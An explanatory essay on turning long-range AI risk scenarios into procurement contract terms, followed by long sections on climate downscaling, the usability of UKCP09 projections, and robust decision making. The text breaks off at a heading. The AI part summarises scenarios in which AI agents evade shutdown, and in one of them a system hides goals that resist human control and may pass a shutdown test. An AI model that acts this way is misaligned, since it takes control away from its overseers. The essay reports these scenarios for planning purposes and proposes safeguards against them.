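# Turning long-range AI risk scenarios into purchasing decisions

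## Long-range AI scenarios and the decisions a buyer makes

Governments, research groups and AI companies publish scenarios of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and planners use it to test whether their plans would work in that future. Several published scenarios end in severe harm, such as AI systems escaping human control or cyberattacks shutting down public services. The same governments and companies also buy AI systems through procurement, in which an organisation works out what it needs, invites offers from suppliers, signs a contract with one of them and checks what is delivered. The contract then governs the supplier's conduct, often for years.

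Long-range AI scenarios have little connection to the decisions a buyer makes. A procurement officer, who runs a purchase and writes or approves its terms, has a closing date, a budget and a draft contract with blanks in it. To fill a blank, the officer needs a requirement for the supplier and a way to check that the supplier has met it. A scenario document describes the world in 2030, so the officer can read even a good one in full and still not know what to write in the contract.

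### *AI Scenarios 2030*

*AI Scenarios 2030* is a fair test case because it was written for officials who have decisions to make. The UK Government Office for Science, which gives the government scientific advice, produced it with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and published it on 15 June 2026. The office hopes that departments will adopt the scenarios as a shared baseline for long-term planning.

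The authors started from six "critical uncertainties", factors that they judged both influential and hard to foresee:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and in which domains it matches or passes people.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries work at the frontier, and who can get at their systems and at what price.
- **Security:** whether AI systems stay controllable and act as intended, and how well malicious actors exploit them.
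- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they grant it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI complements workers or replaces them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether states agree on rules or race each other.

Each factor has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the plausible extremes for 2030. So a 1 on capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a 5 on security still means some malicious use. The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

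| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

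In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, a market correction causes many start-ups to fail, and organisations keep AI under tight control. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own) still surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, and attackers sometimes hijack them. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable but security is much worse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are nearly as capable as the best proprietary ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of their systems, some of which evade shutdown and cause service outages.

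On the middle trajectory, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. In the Augmented Growth scenario, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks and allied countries share safety standards, but many workers struggle when the systems fail. In the Transformation Economy scenario, people are no longer in the loop, two American companies hold nearly all the market, and Britain becomes more dependent on the United States.

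Take-Off is the catastrophic scenario. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most advanced of them has picked up goals during training that lead it to resist human control. It hides this, and its operators have meanwhile given it control of critical systems. Incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. In the outlook to 2040, the harm could become existential.

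The method comes from the first edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office prepared in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and released in April 2025. The office consulted more than 70 experts for that edition and a companion paper on frontier risks. The first edition used five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, for 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote those up as narratives. For the new edition, the office rewrote the evidence and made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption.

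The scores are not measurements. Take-Off has a 1 for safety where its predecessor had a 4, largely because the new edition merged two older scenarios and put more emphasis on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its operators did not intend. An annex to the new edition also gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the narrative gives it a 3. These differences don't affect a workshop exercise, but they would matter a good deal to someone who wanted to tie a contract term to a score.

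The office assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios and says that estimating them is outside the project's scope. It argues for using scenarios because of deep uncertainty, which it describes as a condition that more data and calculation will not resolve. The five scenarios also overlap, since the office expects the real future to mix elements of several or to pass from one into another. Their probabilities would therefore not add up to one, and an officer could not use them in the ordinary way to weigh the cost of a safeguard.

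The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do. The first edition called this "policy off", and it is a sensible choice because a department that wants to test a policy needs a future in which nobody has yet applied one. But the terms on which government buys AI are themselves a government intervention, so the scenarios omit by design the safeguards that a public buyer might demand.

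The Government Office for Science leaves the remaining, sector-specific step to policy teams. They should ask of each scenario, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" The office offers three exercises. In backcasting, a team picks a future it wants and works backwards to the present. Stress testing means running a proposed policy through all five scenarios to see where it fails. The third adds a shock, such as government checks on AI systems failing because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses. Teams should also ask what to monitor to know which future is approaching. The office leaves them to choose the indicators and the values that should cause alarm.

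In the case study, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability, kept the three more advanced scenarios and reinterpreted the other uncertainties for its own field. Adoption became partly a question of whether the health system builds up its own capability or gets locked into a supplier's platform, and global cooperation became partly a question of whether Britain builds its AI or buys it. The department then tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. These are a buyer's concerns, and no other part of the document comes as close to a buyer's perspective. But the case study describes a method and includes no contract terms that the department then proposed to a supplier. Elsewhere in the text, the word "procurement" appears only once, in a sentence about American military decisions in Take-Off.

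Other scenario sets have much the same readership. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers policymakers five scenarios, each with two endings, based on how fast AI progresses and how far one actor dominates it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, presents four scenarios as a baseline for further analysis. A brochure on AI futures for American government by the consultancy EY is a partial exception, because it includes implications for procurement and practical moves for leaders. However, the brochure describes its scenarios as illustrative and disclaims any policy recommendation.

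### Nine points of decision

A purchase is a sequence of decisions shared among the procurement officer, the programme office whose staff will use the system, the IT security function and the lawyers. Titles vary between organisations, but the decisions are usually divided roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the procurement officer can decide | What belongs to others |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | The timetable; whether the description is clear enough to buy against | The programme office decides what the system is for and how much it may do unsupervised |
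| Market research | How to sound out suppliers, and which safeguards and test results to ask them about | Programme and security staff judge whether the answers make technical sense |
| Solicitation (the request for offers) | The type of contract, the clauses, the evidence that an offer must contain | The programme office writes the specification; IT security sets security terms; lawyers review unusual clauses |
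| Evaluation | The conduct of the process, and whether each offer meets its formal conditions | Technical evaluators assess the offers against the stated criteria |
| Award | Whether to sign | Lawyers advise on the contract; a security official decides whether the system may run on the organisation's network |
| Acceptance testing | Formal acceptance or rejection | Programme and security staff design and run the tests |
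| Changes | Whether to alter the contract, and at what price | The programme office asks for the change; IT security decides whether a new model version needs fresh approval |
| Renewal | Whether to extend or to compete the work again | The programme office reports on performance and on whether it still needs the system |
| Exit | Notice of termination, and the financial settlement | IT staff recover the data and cut off access; lawyers handle disputes |

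Much of what the scenarios warn about depends on the first row. The British report treats how much access and autonomy an AI system gets as part of the uncertainty about adoption. In a purchase, the programme office chooses this before the procurement officer starts drafting. The evaluation stage is late to raise a new concern, because a public buyer must normally judge offers on the criteria in the solicitation.

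The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for US federal agencies, gives contracting officers the power to bind the government. According to SamSearch's *FAR 1.602-2*, a commercial site's summary of the rule on their duties, a contracting officer ensures that the parties comply with the contract, protects the government's interests, treats contractors fairly and seeks advice from technical and legal specialists. The officer can also appoint representatives, in writing, to help oversee the work. According to the same summary, the officer must verify before award that the purchase meets the applicable requirements. The officer therefore doesn't need to know whether an AI agent could evade shutdown, as long as a colleague who does know tells them in time.

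The officer also cannot reword standard terms at will. Under the codified FAR, using a standard clause with unauthorised wording is a deviation, which for a single contract generally requires approval from the agency head or a delegate and a written justification in the file. A requirement specific to one purchase can often go into the technical specification instead, which is another reason the programme office matters so much.

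Timing also limits the officer. By default, changes to the FAR apply to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. An officer may add them to an existing contract only with "appropriate consideration", which in contract law means that each side gives something of value. AI capabilities can change substantially during a contract. The Government Office for Science cites estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software task leading models complete with about 50% success rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office cautions that the figure does not carry over to other kinds of work. A three-year contract from March 2024 would have kept its original terms throughout that change unless the buyer had reserved a right to revise them or had negotiated a revision.

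In June 2026 the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules to rewrite the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Agencies had begun working under temporary versions the year before. The second round of proposed rules covers 16 parts of the FAR, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The proposal in the Federal Register cuts mandates to reinforce contracting officers' discretion. That could help with AI, where standard terms are bound to lag, but it will help little if officers have no usable terms to insert.

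Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* describes a new Part 4, on administrative matters, that follows a purchase from pre-solicitation through solicitation, evaluation and award to post-award. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* reports a planned change to termination for convenience, in which the government ends a contract without any fault by the supplier. The supplier has had one year to submit its settlement proposal, and the plan would cut that to 90 days.

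A company goes through the same nine points with fewer rules. It can generally approach one supplier without advertising, change its criteria halfway through and press for a single term in the middle of negotiations. In a small firm, one person, such as the head of IT, may define the need, try the product and renew the subscription. But many companies lack the leverage to negotiate and accept a supplier's standard online terms. They have no drafting stage and decide only whether to sign, which settings to switch on and when to leave.

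### One worry as scenario, control and requirement

Scenario writers and buyers use some of the same words to mean different things. A scenario, in the sense above, normally has no probability attached. A forecast is a statement of what will happen by a given date, or how likely it is, such as an estimate of when AI will match human experts. A risk, in the narrow sense that a buyer can budget for, is a possible harm whose likelihood and severity someone can estimate. An hour-long outage of a supplier's service is one example, since the buyer can count past outages. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model for estimating them, as with the chance that an AI system will one day resist its operators.

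For a buyer, a control is a measure that makes an unwanted event less likely or limits its harm. A requirement is a contract term that obliges the supplier to do or show something that can be checked. Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to update its case records, and someone there has read Open Frontier and worries that staff might be unable to stop the agent.

- **As a scenario:** by 2030 operators occasionally lose control of AI agents, which evade shutdown and disrupt services.
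- **As a control:** agency staff can cut off the agent's access to every system it uses, by a route that the agent cannot alter.
- **As a requirement:** the supplier shall provide a function with which agency staff can revoke all of the agent's access within five minutes, and shall demonstrate it on the agency's test system before acceptance.

Only the last of these can go into a contract, because it is the only one that lets the two sides agree on whether the supplier has complied. The five-minute figure is invented for the example. No scenario contains such a figure, and a forecast giving the event a 2% chance would not provide one either. The agency has to work it out from how many records the agent can alter in a minute, how many wrong ones the staff could correct, and how long the service can run without the agent.

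The requirement also addresses only part of the worry. It suits agents that malfunction or get hijacked, which can happen even in Slow Burn. But a system like the one in Take-Off, which conceals its aims while its operators look for faults, might easily pass the demonstration.

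## Downscaling: turning climate projections into local figures

Engineers who plan for climate change have long faced the same lack of figures. A global projection may show the world warming by two or three degrees this century, but a drainage engineer has to decide how many millimetres of rain a pipe should carry in a day. Climate scientists try to supply such figures through downscaling, which derives detailed local figures from coarse global projections. The word is only an analogy when applied to AI, but in climate science it covers several working techniques, and researchers have studied what planners do with the results.

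### From a global grid to a single site

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the oceans into a three-dimensional grid of boxes. At each short step of simulated time, a computer solves equations for the movement of air, water and heat in every box. Each box has one value for temperature, one for humidity and so on. In HadCM3, the global model behind the British projections of 2009, a box measures nearly 300 kilometres from north to south. A handful of boxes covers Britain, so one box can contain both wet hills and dry lowlands. Thunderstorms are far smaller than a box, so modellers represent their average effect with simplified formulas.

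In dynamical downscaling, scientists run a regional climate model over a limited area such as north-western Europe. It uses much the same physics as the global model but on a finer grid, with boxes perhaps 25 or 50 kilometres wide. The global model supplies the wind, temperature and humidity at the edges of the area every few simulated hours. The regional model then calculates what happens when that air meets hills and coastlines that the global grid smooths away. It can't correct errors in the global model's output. If the global model produces too few Atlantic storms heading towards Britain, the regional model will too. The method also takes a lot of computing time, which limits how many global models a team can downscale.

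Statistical downscaling needs no second physical model. Researchers take several decades of measurements and fit an equation that links large-scale weather, which global models simulate fairly well, to a local quantity such as daily rainfall at one gauge. In general form:

R = f(X) + e

Here R is the local rainfall, X is a set of large-scale variables such as air pressure and humidity, and e is the part of R that the equation doesn't explain. The researchers then feed in X from a global model's simulation of, say, the 2050s. This takes little computing, so they can do it for many models. But it requires a long local record, and it assumes that f will stay the same in a warmer climate, which researchers can't verify from past records.

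Bias correction adjusts a model's projections for errors found when it simulates the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 60 mm of rain for an average January at a site where gauges measured 75 mm. The measured rainfall is 1.25 times the model's figure, so the analyst multiplies the model's future January totals by 1.25, and a projected 66 mm becomes 82.5 mm. More elaborate versions correct light, moderate and heavy rain separately. The corrected model matches the past record almost by construction, so a planner can learn very little about the future from the match. The analyst has assumed that the model's error will stay the same as the climate changes.

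The simplest method is the change factor. It ignores the model's absolute values and uses only the ratio between them:

future local figure = observed local figure × (model value for the future ÷ model value for the past)

In a hypothetical example, a drain is designed for 80 mm of rain in a day, a figure engineers derived from local gauges. Several climate models simulate heavy rain for the recent past and for the 2050s, and the ratio of future to past rainfall ranges from 1.05 to 1.40 across the models.

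| Change factor | Calculation | Future design rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 80 mm × 1.05 | 84 mm |
| 1.15 | 80 mm × 1.15 | 92 mm |
| 1.25 | 80 mm × 1.25 | 100 mm |
| 1.40 | 80 mm × 1.40 | 112 mm |

The engineer now has figures in the right unit, and all their local detail comes from the gauge. Two towns in the same grid box get the same factor, even if one of them lies in the shelter of a mountain. A single factor also preserves the old sequence of wet and dry days, so it cannot show whether dry spells will get longer. For a simple average, the change factor and bias correction are the same calculation in a different order, and both give 75 × 66 ÷ 60 = 82.5 mm for the January figures above.

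Someone still has to decide whether the engineer should build for 84 mm or 112 mm. In flood planning, an authority sometimes makes that decision by prescribing an allowance.

### One site, 120 answers

The spread in that table came only from the choice of global model. A full study involves several more choices. If the planners run 3 paths for future greenhouse gas emissions through 5 global models, they get 15 simulations. Applying 4 downscaling methods to each simulation gives 60 versions of the local climate. Using 2 impact models, for example two ways of calculating river flow from rainfall, then gives 120 answers for one site.

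Wilby and Dessai (2010), in *Robust adaptation to climate change*, call this widening range a cascade of uncertainty. The cascade starts with population and economic growth, which drive emissions, and continues through global and regional models to local impacts and possible responses. Foley (2010), in *Uncertainty in regional climate modelling*, traces the uncertainty from the emissions scenario through the global model to the regional one, and insists that planners account for it before relying on the output.

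If 90 of the 120 answers show higher floods, that does not mean the chance of higher floods is 75%. Global models share ideas and in some cases computer code, so their agreement may come from a common error. Jebeile and Roussos point out in *Usability of climate information* that an ensemble (a collection of model runs) contains whichever models research groups happen to have built, so it is not a random sample of the possible climates. The emission paths have no agreed probabilities, because they depend on what people decide to do.

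The planners would not know more if they ran only one model with one method. They would get one answer instead of 120, but the other 119 would be as plausible as before. Downscaling adds local detail, which can be useful where hills or coasts shape the weather, but it does not make the projected large-scale change more accurate. If the global model gets the change over the North Atlantic wrong, a finer map will repeat the error in every cell.

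### The UK Climate Projections 2009

British climate scientists argued about how detailed a map they should offer in the UK Climate Projections 2009 (UKCP09). The Met Office Hadley Centre, the climate research arm of the national weather service, produced the projections for the environment department, Defra. Porter and Dessai (2016) give an inside account of the work in *Is co-producing science for adaptation decision-making a risk worth taking?*

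The previous set of scenarios, from 2002, gave single values on a 50 km grid. Users found the grid too coarse for local decisions and wanted clearer information about uncertainty. So the Met Office halved the spacing to 25 km, which divided the country's land into 434 cells. On the advice of a panel of users, it also grouped the cells into 23 river basins and 16 administrative regions. Anyone could get online a probability distribution for changes in temperature, rainfall and other variables up to the end of the century, for each place and each of three emission paths.

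To get the probabilities, the scientists ran the Met Office's model many times with slightly different settings for processes that nobody fully understands. They compared the spread of results with those from other centres' models, and used a regional model and a statistical method to reach a resolution of 25 km. The probabilities are Bayesian, meaning they express how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome. Each probability applies only within a given emission path, because the Met Office assigned no probabilities to the paths themselves.

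IEMA's *Pinning down the detail* gives an example of the local figures a user received. For London in the 2050s, on the medium path, the change in summer rainfall ranged from a 43% decrease to a 16% increase. A water manager starting from, say, 100 mm would have to consider anything from 57 to 116 mm. The range is specific to London, but it doesn't show whether summers there will get wetter or drier.

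The Oxford physicist Myles Allen objected to the scale, telling the BBC in 2009 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had deliberately avoided probabilistic projections that fine. According to Porter and Dessai, the panel considered outputs of this kind reliable only at about 1,000 km in its fourth assessment. A square of that width has 1,600 times the area of a UKCP09 cell. Another climate scientist told Porter and Dessai that neighbouring distributions were so similar that one point in the north of the country and one in the south would have worked as well.

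In papers published in 2013 and 2015, Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth criticised UKCP09's probabilities. The Met Office had used the differences between its model and other centres' models to estimate how far its own might be from reality. But all current models share some errors. If they all misrepresent a process in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the error, and the resulting probabilities can be badly misleading. Statistical treatment afterwards is unlikely to fix this, especially for a climate unlike any on record. Porter and Dessai report that the three also worried that UKCP09 blurred the line between a valuable research programme and a tool that people could trust for managing risk.

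The Met Office had several replies. Its chief scientist, John Mitchell, had written to *New Scientist* in 2007, while the projections were being prepared, that government and industry could not wait for nearly perfect regional projections and would rather decide with imperfect models than with no information. The published report warned that confidence was highest at continental scale and that the 25 km figures were only indicative. An independent panel reviewed the science, and journals published the methods. One of the scientists defended the Bayesian framework, arguing that it put every assumption into the mathematics, where others could dispute it.

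Mitchell was right that planners shouldn't wait for perfect models, but that doesn't mean they need probabilities for 25 km squares. A coarser set of ranges would also have given them imperfect information in time. The warnings were honest, but one Met Office scientist admitted that people tend to skip them and go straight to the detailed data. None of the replies resolves the problem of shared errors. Nobody can yet compare a projection for the 2080s with the weather of the 2080s, so the argument has to be about method, and on method the critics seem to have the stronger case.

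Users heard little of this argument. Some researchers first raised their concerns privately, partly because they feared helping people who deny climate change. British climate research also depends heavily on the Met Office's model and supercomputer, and one scientist said that "shouting too loudly" would be a poor career move for junior colleagues. Officials set up the review panel only late in the process, after scientists had approached them in private. The Met Office replaced UKCP09 with a new set of projections in 2018.

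### Useful, usable and used

Even if the critics were wrong and all of UKCP09's probabilities were sound, a planner might have been unable to use them. Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad (2012) study this problem in *Narrowing the climate information usability gap*. The usability gap is the difference between the information that researchers produce and the information that a decision-maker can act on.

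Lemos and colleagues distinguish useful information, which scientists expect to help somebody, from usable information, which a particular user can see how to apply to a particular decision. Other researchers have added a third stage, actual use, because people often leave usable information unused. Whether they use it depends on the rules they work under, their budget and staff, and their authority to act. The engineer's range of 84 to 112 mm is useful. It is usable if the design standard accepts a range or specifies which end to take, and the engineer will use it only if the client can pay for the larger pipe.

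Much of this research relies on three tests that David Cash and colleagues set out in the early 2000s. Jebeile and Roussos explain them as follows:

- **Salience:** the information is relevant to the user and to the decision at hand.
- **Credibility:** the user finds it believable and authoritative. Scientific rigour contributes to this, and so does agreement with what the user already knows.
- **Legitimacy:** the user believes that the process behind the information was unbiased and respected the values of those it affects.

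An assessment can also come too late to be useful. Jebeile and Roussos mention an American assessment of acid rain that took 11 years and appeared a year after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which it might have informed.

Lemos and colleagues explain the gap by three factors: fit, interplay and interaction. Fit is the user's view of whether the information suits the decision. Interplay concerns the user's existing knowledge and routines. In one study they cite, American water managers avoided climate forecasts because they feared blame if they departed from established practice and something went wrong. In the south-western United States, researchers built climate information into the managers' water models, but the managers still kept to their familiar documents. Water managers in Western Australia, who faced severe shortages, thought it riskier to ignore the information. Interaction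 is the amount and quality of contact between the people who produce information and those who use it. It can improve fit and interplay, because scientists learn what a decision involves and users learn what a model cannot do.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from seasonal forecasts. A farmer or water manager learns within months whether a seasonal forecast was right, and can come to trust the source or give up on it. Someone who uses a projection for 2080 gets no such feedback, so the findings may only partly apply to long-range projections.

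### How climate scientists pictured their users

Tang and Dessai (2012), in *Usable science?*, studied the gap using UKCP09's long-range projections. They analysed organisations' adaptation reports, ran a survey and interviewed decision-makers, producers of climate knowledge and people who translate it for others. They judged the projections by Cash's three tests.

People saw UKCP09 as credible and legitimate because of its sophistication, its source of funding and the reputation of the organisations behind it. Its salience varied between users, who needed some scientific competence and familiarity with climate data to connect the projections with their own decisions. The Bayesian probabilities increased credibility and legitimacy but made the projections less relevant to decisions, which suggests that better science alone may not close the gap between the two.

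Porter and Dessai carried out 48 interviews in the summer of 2013 for their account of how this came about. They interviewed 15 Met Office staff who had built the projections, 15 researchers who had reviewed or used them, and 18 officials and intermediaries. Many of the intermediaries worked for the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), an organisation in Oxford that linked scientists with users. *Mini-me*, a later paper by Porter and Dessai, examines why climate scientists misunderstand their users. It reports 45 interviews from the same summer, 15 in each group. The title refers to experts who imagine users as smaller copies of themselves.

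| What the Met Office scientists thought or knew | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The intended users were academics and consultants | 14 |
| They themselves had never met any "real users" | 11 |
| They had little sympathy with people who found the projections impossible to use | 12 |
| The projections could be too complex for some users | 3 |
| They knew that users also wanted simple storylines, more variables or single values | 6 |
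| Finding out what users need is a job for UKCIP and similar bodies | 13 |

By contrast, 12 of the 15 officials and UKCIP staff thought the projections were for everyone from researchers to decision-makers. UKCIP knew, for example, that building engineers wanted figures for sunshine and wind to calculate a building's energy performance. Other users wanted one number to put into a procedure they already had. The scientists offered a full probability distribution, with up to 10,000 sampled outcomes, and left users to decide how much risk to accept.

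The finer grid could also mislead users. One Met Office scientist summed up the advice to them as "here's a map, but don't think of it as a map". The results for separate cells were not spatially coherent, so users could not combine neighbouring cells to get a figure for a larger area.

The Met Office's scientists pictured users as good with numbers because they mostly heard from users who were. UKCIP answered the simple questions itself and passed on the technical ones. Meanwhile, one UKCIP officer recalled that researchers fell from 80% of the 2002 scenarios' users at first to 20% by 2006 or 2007. The Met Office's contract required original, world-leading science as well as policy advice, and its staff needed journal articles to advance their careers. A Bayesian method that nobody had tried at this scale met both needs. When UKCIP surveyed users in 2006, some called probabilities a mistake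 because so few people could interpret them, but by then the modelling had gone too far to reverse.

An initial survey after the release found that 43% of users were satisfied. Porter, Dessai and Tang (2012), in *Climate Scenarios, Decision-Making and Uncertainty*, report that among the rest, people who couldn't examine the data relied on condensed summaries, picked out convenient graphics or paid consultants to interpret the results. The probabilities were supposed to give users more control over risk, but many became more dependent on experts. Porter and colleagues add that training helps mainly large organisations, which can spare staff to attend it.

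These interviews cover one project, took place four years after its release, and include only 15 Met Office scientists. Porter and Dessai also chose people who had built, reviewed or promoted the projections, so most of what they learned about users came from intermediaries. But the UKCIP survey and the separate study by Tang and Dessai had similar findings. The excuse of contracts and careers is weaker than it seems, because *Mini-me* cites research on Dutch climate scientists who overcame similar obstacles. They gave up some scientific prestige so that as many people as possible would use their work.

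### The cost of working together

The usual remedy for the usability gap is joint production, in which scientists and users develop the information together from the start. For UKCP09, a panel of users met the scientists every three months for three years. Twelve of the 15 Met Office scientists found the meetings valuable, though 10 of those 12 also called the meetings very confusing. Some panel members came only once, and others sent junior staff. Researchers, water companies and other highly numerate users dominated the discussion, so the panel tended to confirm the scientists' existing picture of users.

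Lemos and colleagues accept that joint production makes information more usable, but say that it takes a lot of staff, money and technical resources and is hard to keep going without dedicated funds. There are also far more users than scientists. In *Actionable Knowledge for Environmental Decision Making*, Kirchhoff, Lemos and Dessai (2013) add that most successes involved particular decision-makers in particular settings, and that as the effects of climate change spread, demand may soon exceed what such close collaboration can supply. They propose studying users in groups with similar needs instead of one at a time.

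Two substitutes take less of the scientists' time. Scientists can work with an agency or trade body that then serves its own members, an approach that Lemos and colleagues call wholesaling. Scientists can also provide toolkits that let users in one sector adapt the data themselves, but Lemos and colleagues say that the costs of toolkits, and the institutions needed to support them, require further research.

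### Whether the gap has narrowed

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the European Union's record of a research project that Dessai led, draws on more than 140 interviews and almost 100 adaptation reports from British organisations. It found that people knew more about climate projections and could get them more easily after the launch of UKCP09, but that problems of salience remained.

The newest evidence is less encouraging. Rüsenberg and Fleischhut (2026) say in *A behavioral change approach to understanding true demand for future climate information* that the gap "remains unbridged" despite climate services and joint production. They held four online focus groups about decadal predictions with 24 experts in German agriculture and forestry, from federal research bodies, universities, state agencies and advisory services. These predictions cover roughly the next ten years and should in principle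 suit a farmer or forester better than a projection for 2080.

Two modellers used climate predictions in their research for periods from a few weeks to a decade ahead. The other experts neither used such predictions nor knew of anyone who used them in practice. They found the predictions imprecise and poorly suited to decisions. Most of the groups also thought better predictions mattered less than things such as money, regulation and the supply of suitable plants. For example, a farmer who wants to grow sunflowers because of drought first needs somebody to buy and process them. Some farmers had switched to early-ripening wheat after several dry years, and then a wet year ruined its protein content.

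Rüsenberg and Fleischhut describe three ways in which such conditions hide a possible demand for information. Demand is masked when people lack the knowledge to see how a prediction could help them, blocked when they have no means of acting on it, and unexpressed when they lack the motivation to ask. Once the discussion turned to what the weather might do, the experts did name things they would like to know, such as the risk of drought over several years, to help with decisions on irrigation and tree species.

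The study is small, and most of its participants advise farmers and foresters or do research for them. The researchers spoke to each group only once, so the study cannot measure a trend. The experts and the people they advise already relied on scenario-based long-term projections, along with past observations and short-term weather data, so the failure to use decadal predictions doesn't show that people ignore every climate projection. It is evidence, though, that a nearer time horizon alone doesn't make information usable.

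The experts also described how people decide without predictions. Farmers copy their neighbours, rely on experience or wait until a problem appears. Some farmers and foresters spread their risks over several crops or tree species, and foresters also plan for the worst case. Rüsenberg and Fleischhut think that some of these simple rules may work as well as a strategy based on uncertain predictions, although they did not test this. They want researchers to establish which decisions better information would improve before investing in producing it.

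## Starting from the decision: thresholds, pathways and design allowances

A projection is easier to use when the planner already knows which figure would change the plan. In the earlier drain example, climate models projected anywhere from 84 to 112 mm of rain in a day. If the street floods at 95 mm, the engineer needs to find out whether any credible future brings more rain than that, and how soon, but doesn't need to decide which model is right.

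In *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, Reeder and Ranger describe this as a switch from a science-first to a context-first approach. Science-first planners begin with climate projections, work out the impacts and then look for measures. Uncertainty grows with each step, which can make the measures impractical to compare. Context-first planners begin with what they want to protect. They find the point at which the present arrangements fail, list their options, and turn to detailed projections last, if at all.

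Starting from the decision doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but many of the 120 answers for one site may lead to the same decision, and then nobody needs to choose between them. Scientists still have to supply an upper limit on how bad things could get, because without one a planner can't tell which failure points matter.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out one version of this approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In robust decision making, analysts take a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

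1. Decision-makers and analysts list their goals, the measures open to them and the uncertain factors outside their control, and build a model that links the three.
2. The analysts run a candidate plan, often the existing one, through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. They mark every run in which the plan misses a goal. A statistical search then looks for the few conditions that those runs share, such as rainfall up by more than a fifth while the town keeps growing.
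4. They change the plan to cope better with those conditions and run it again.
5. Decision-makers compare the costs and remaining weak spots of the plans, and judge whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to justify paying for protection.

People need to agree on a probability only at the last step, when the question is narrow. Those who cannot agree on the odds of every possible climate may still agree that one particular combination of conditions is worth insuring against.

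Analysts often compare plans by their regret, the extra cost of having chosen a plan that turns out not to be the best one:

regret = cost of the plan in a given future − cost of the cheapest plan in that future

In this invented example, a pipe sized for 84 mm of rain costs £1.0 million, one for 100 mm costs £1.2 million and one for 112 mm costs £1.5 million. If the pipe turns out too small, floods cause £1.0 million of damage. The town could also lay the 100 mm pipe and spend £50,000 on a strip of land beside it, where it could add a second pipe for £300,000 if the rain gets heavier. The table gives the regret in thousands of pounds.

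| Plan | 84 mm | 92 mm | 100 mm | 112 mm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe for 84 mm | 0 | 800 | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| Pipe for 100 mm | 200 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Pipe for 112 mm | 500 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 500 |
| Pipe for 100 mm plus land | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |

The plan with the spare land is never the cheapest, but it never costs much more than the cheapest. It relies on the town noticing the heavier rain and laying the second pipe before the flood. The ranking also depends on the damage estimate. If a flood cost only £100,000, the smallest pipe would be the cheapest in every future.

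The method needs a model that runs quickly and staff who can interpret thousands of results, which a small council is unlikely to have. It can also find only failures that the model can produce. If the analysts leave out a factor, such as a blocked outlet downstream, no number of runs will reveal that the plan is vulnerable to it.

### Adaptive pathways

The spare strip of land is valuable because it lets the town postpone part of its decision. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who worked on water management in the Netherlands, developed a procedure for postponing decisions in this way in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). In their procedure, a plan is a sequence of measures with rules for moving from one to the next.

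For each measure, the planners first find its tipping point, the condition at which it stops meeting the objective. A flood wall might protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 cm. That figure depends on the wall and the town, so it stays the same in every climate scenario. The scenarios only determine when the sea gets there:

years until failure = rise the wall can take ÷ rise per year

latest year to decide = year of failure − years needed to plan and build the next measure

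The sea at Southend rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review by the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. At that rate the wall would last 139 years, but at 10 mm a year it would last 50. If a replacement takes 20 years, the town has to decide by year 119 in the slow case and by year 30 in the fast one.

The planners then draw the measures as lines on a map like a metro plan. Each line ends at its tipping point, and stations before that point show where the town can change to another line. Some changes are impossible, for instance when houses already occupy the land that a bigger wall would need. The planners choose a preferred route, decide what to do now to keep other routes open, and agree on triggers, which are observable events or measured values that set off specified actions. For example, the town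 starts work on the next measure when the tide gauge reaches an agreed reading.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

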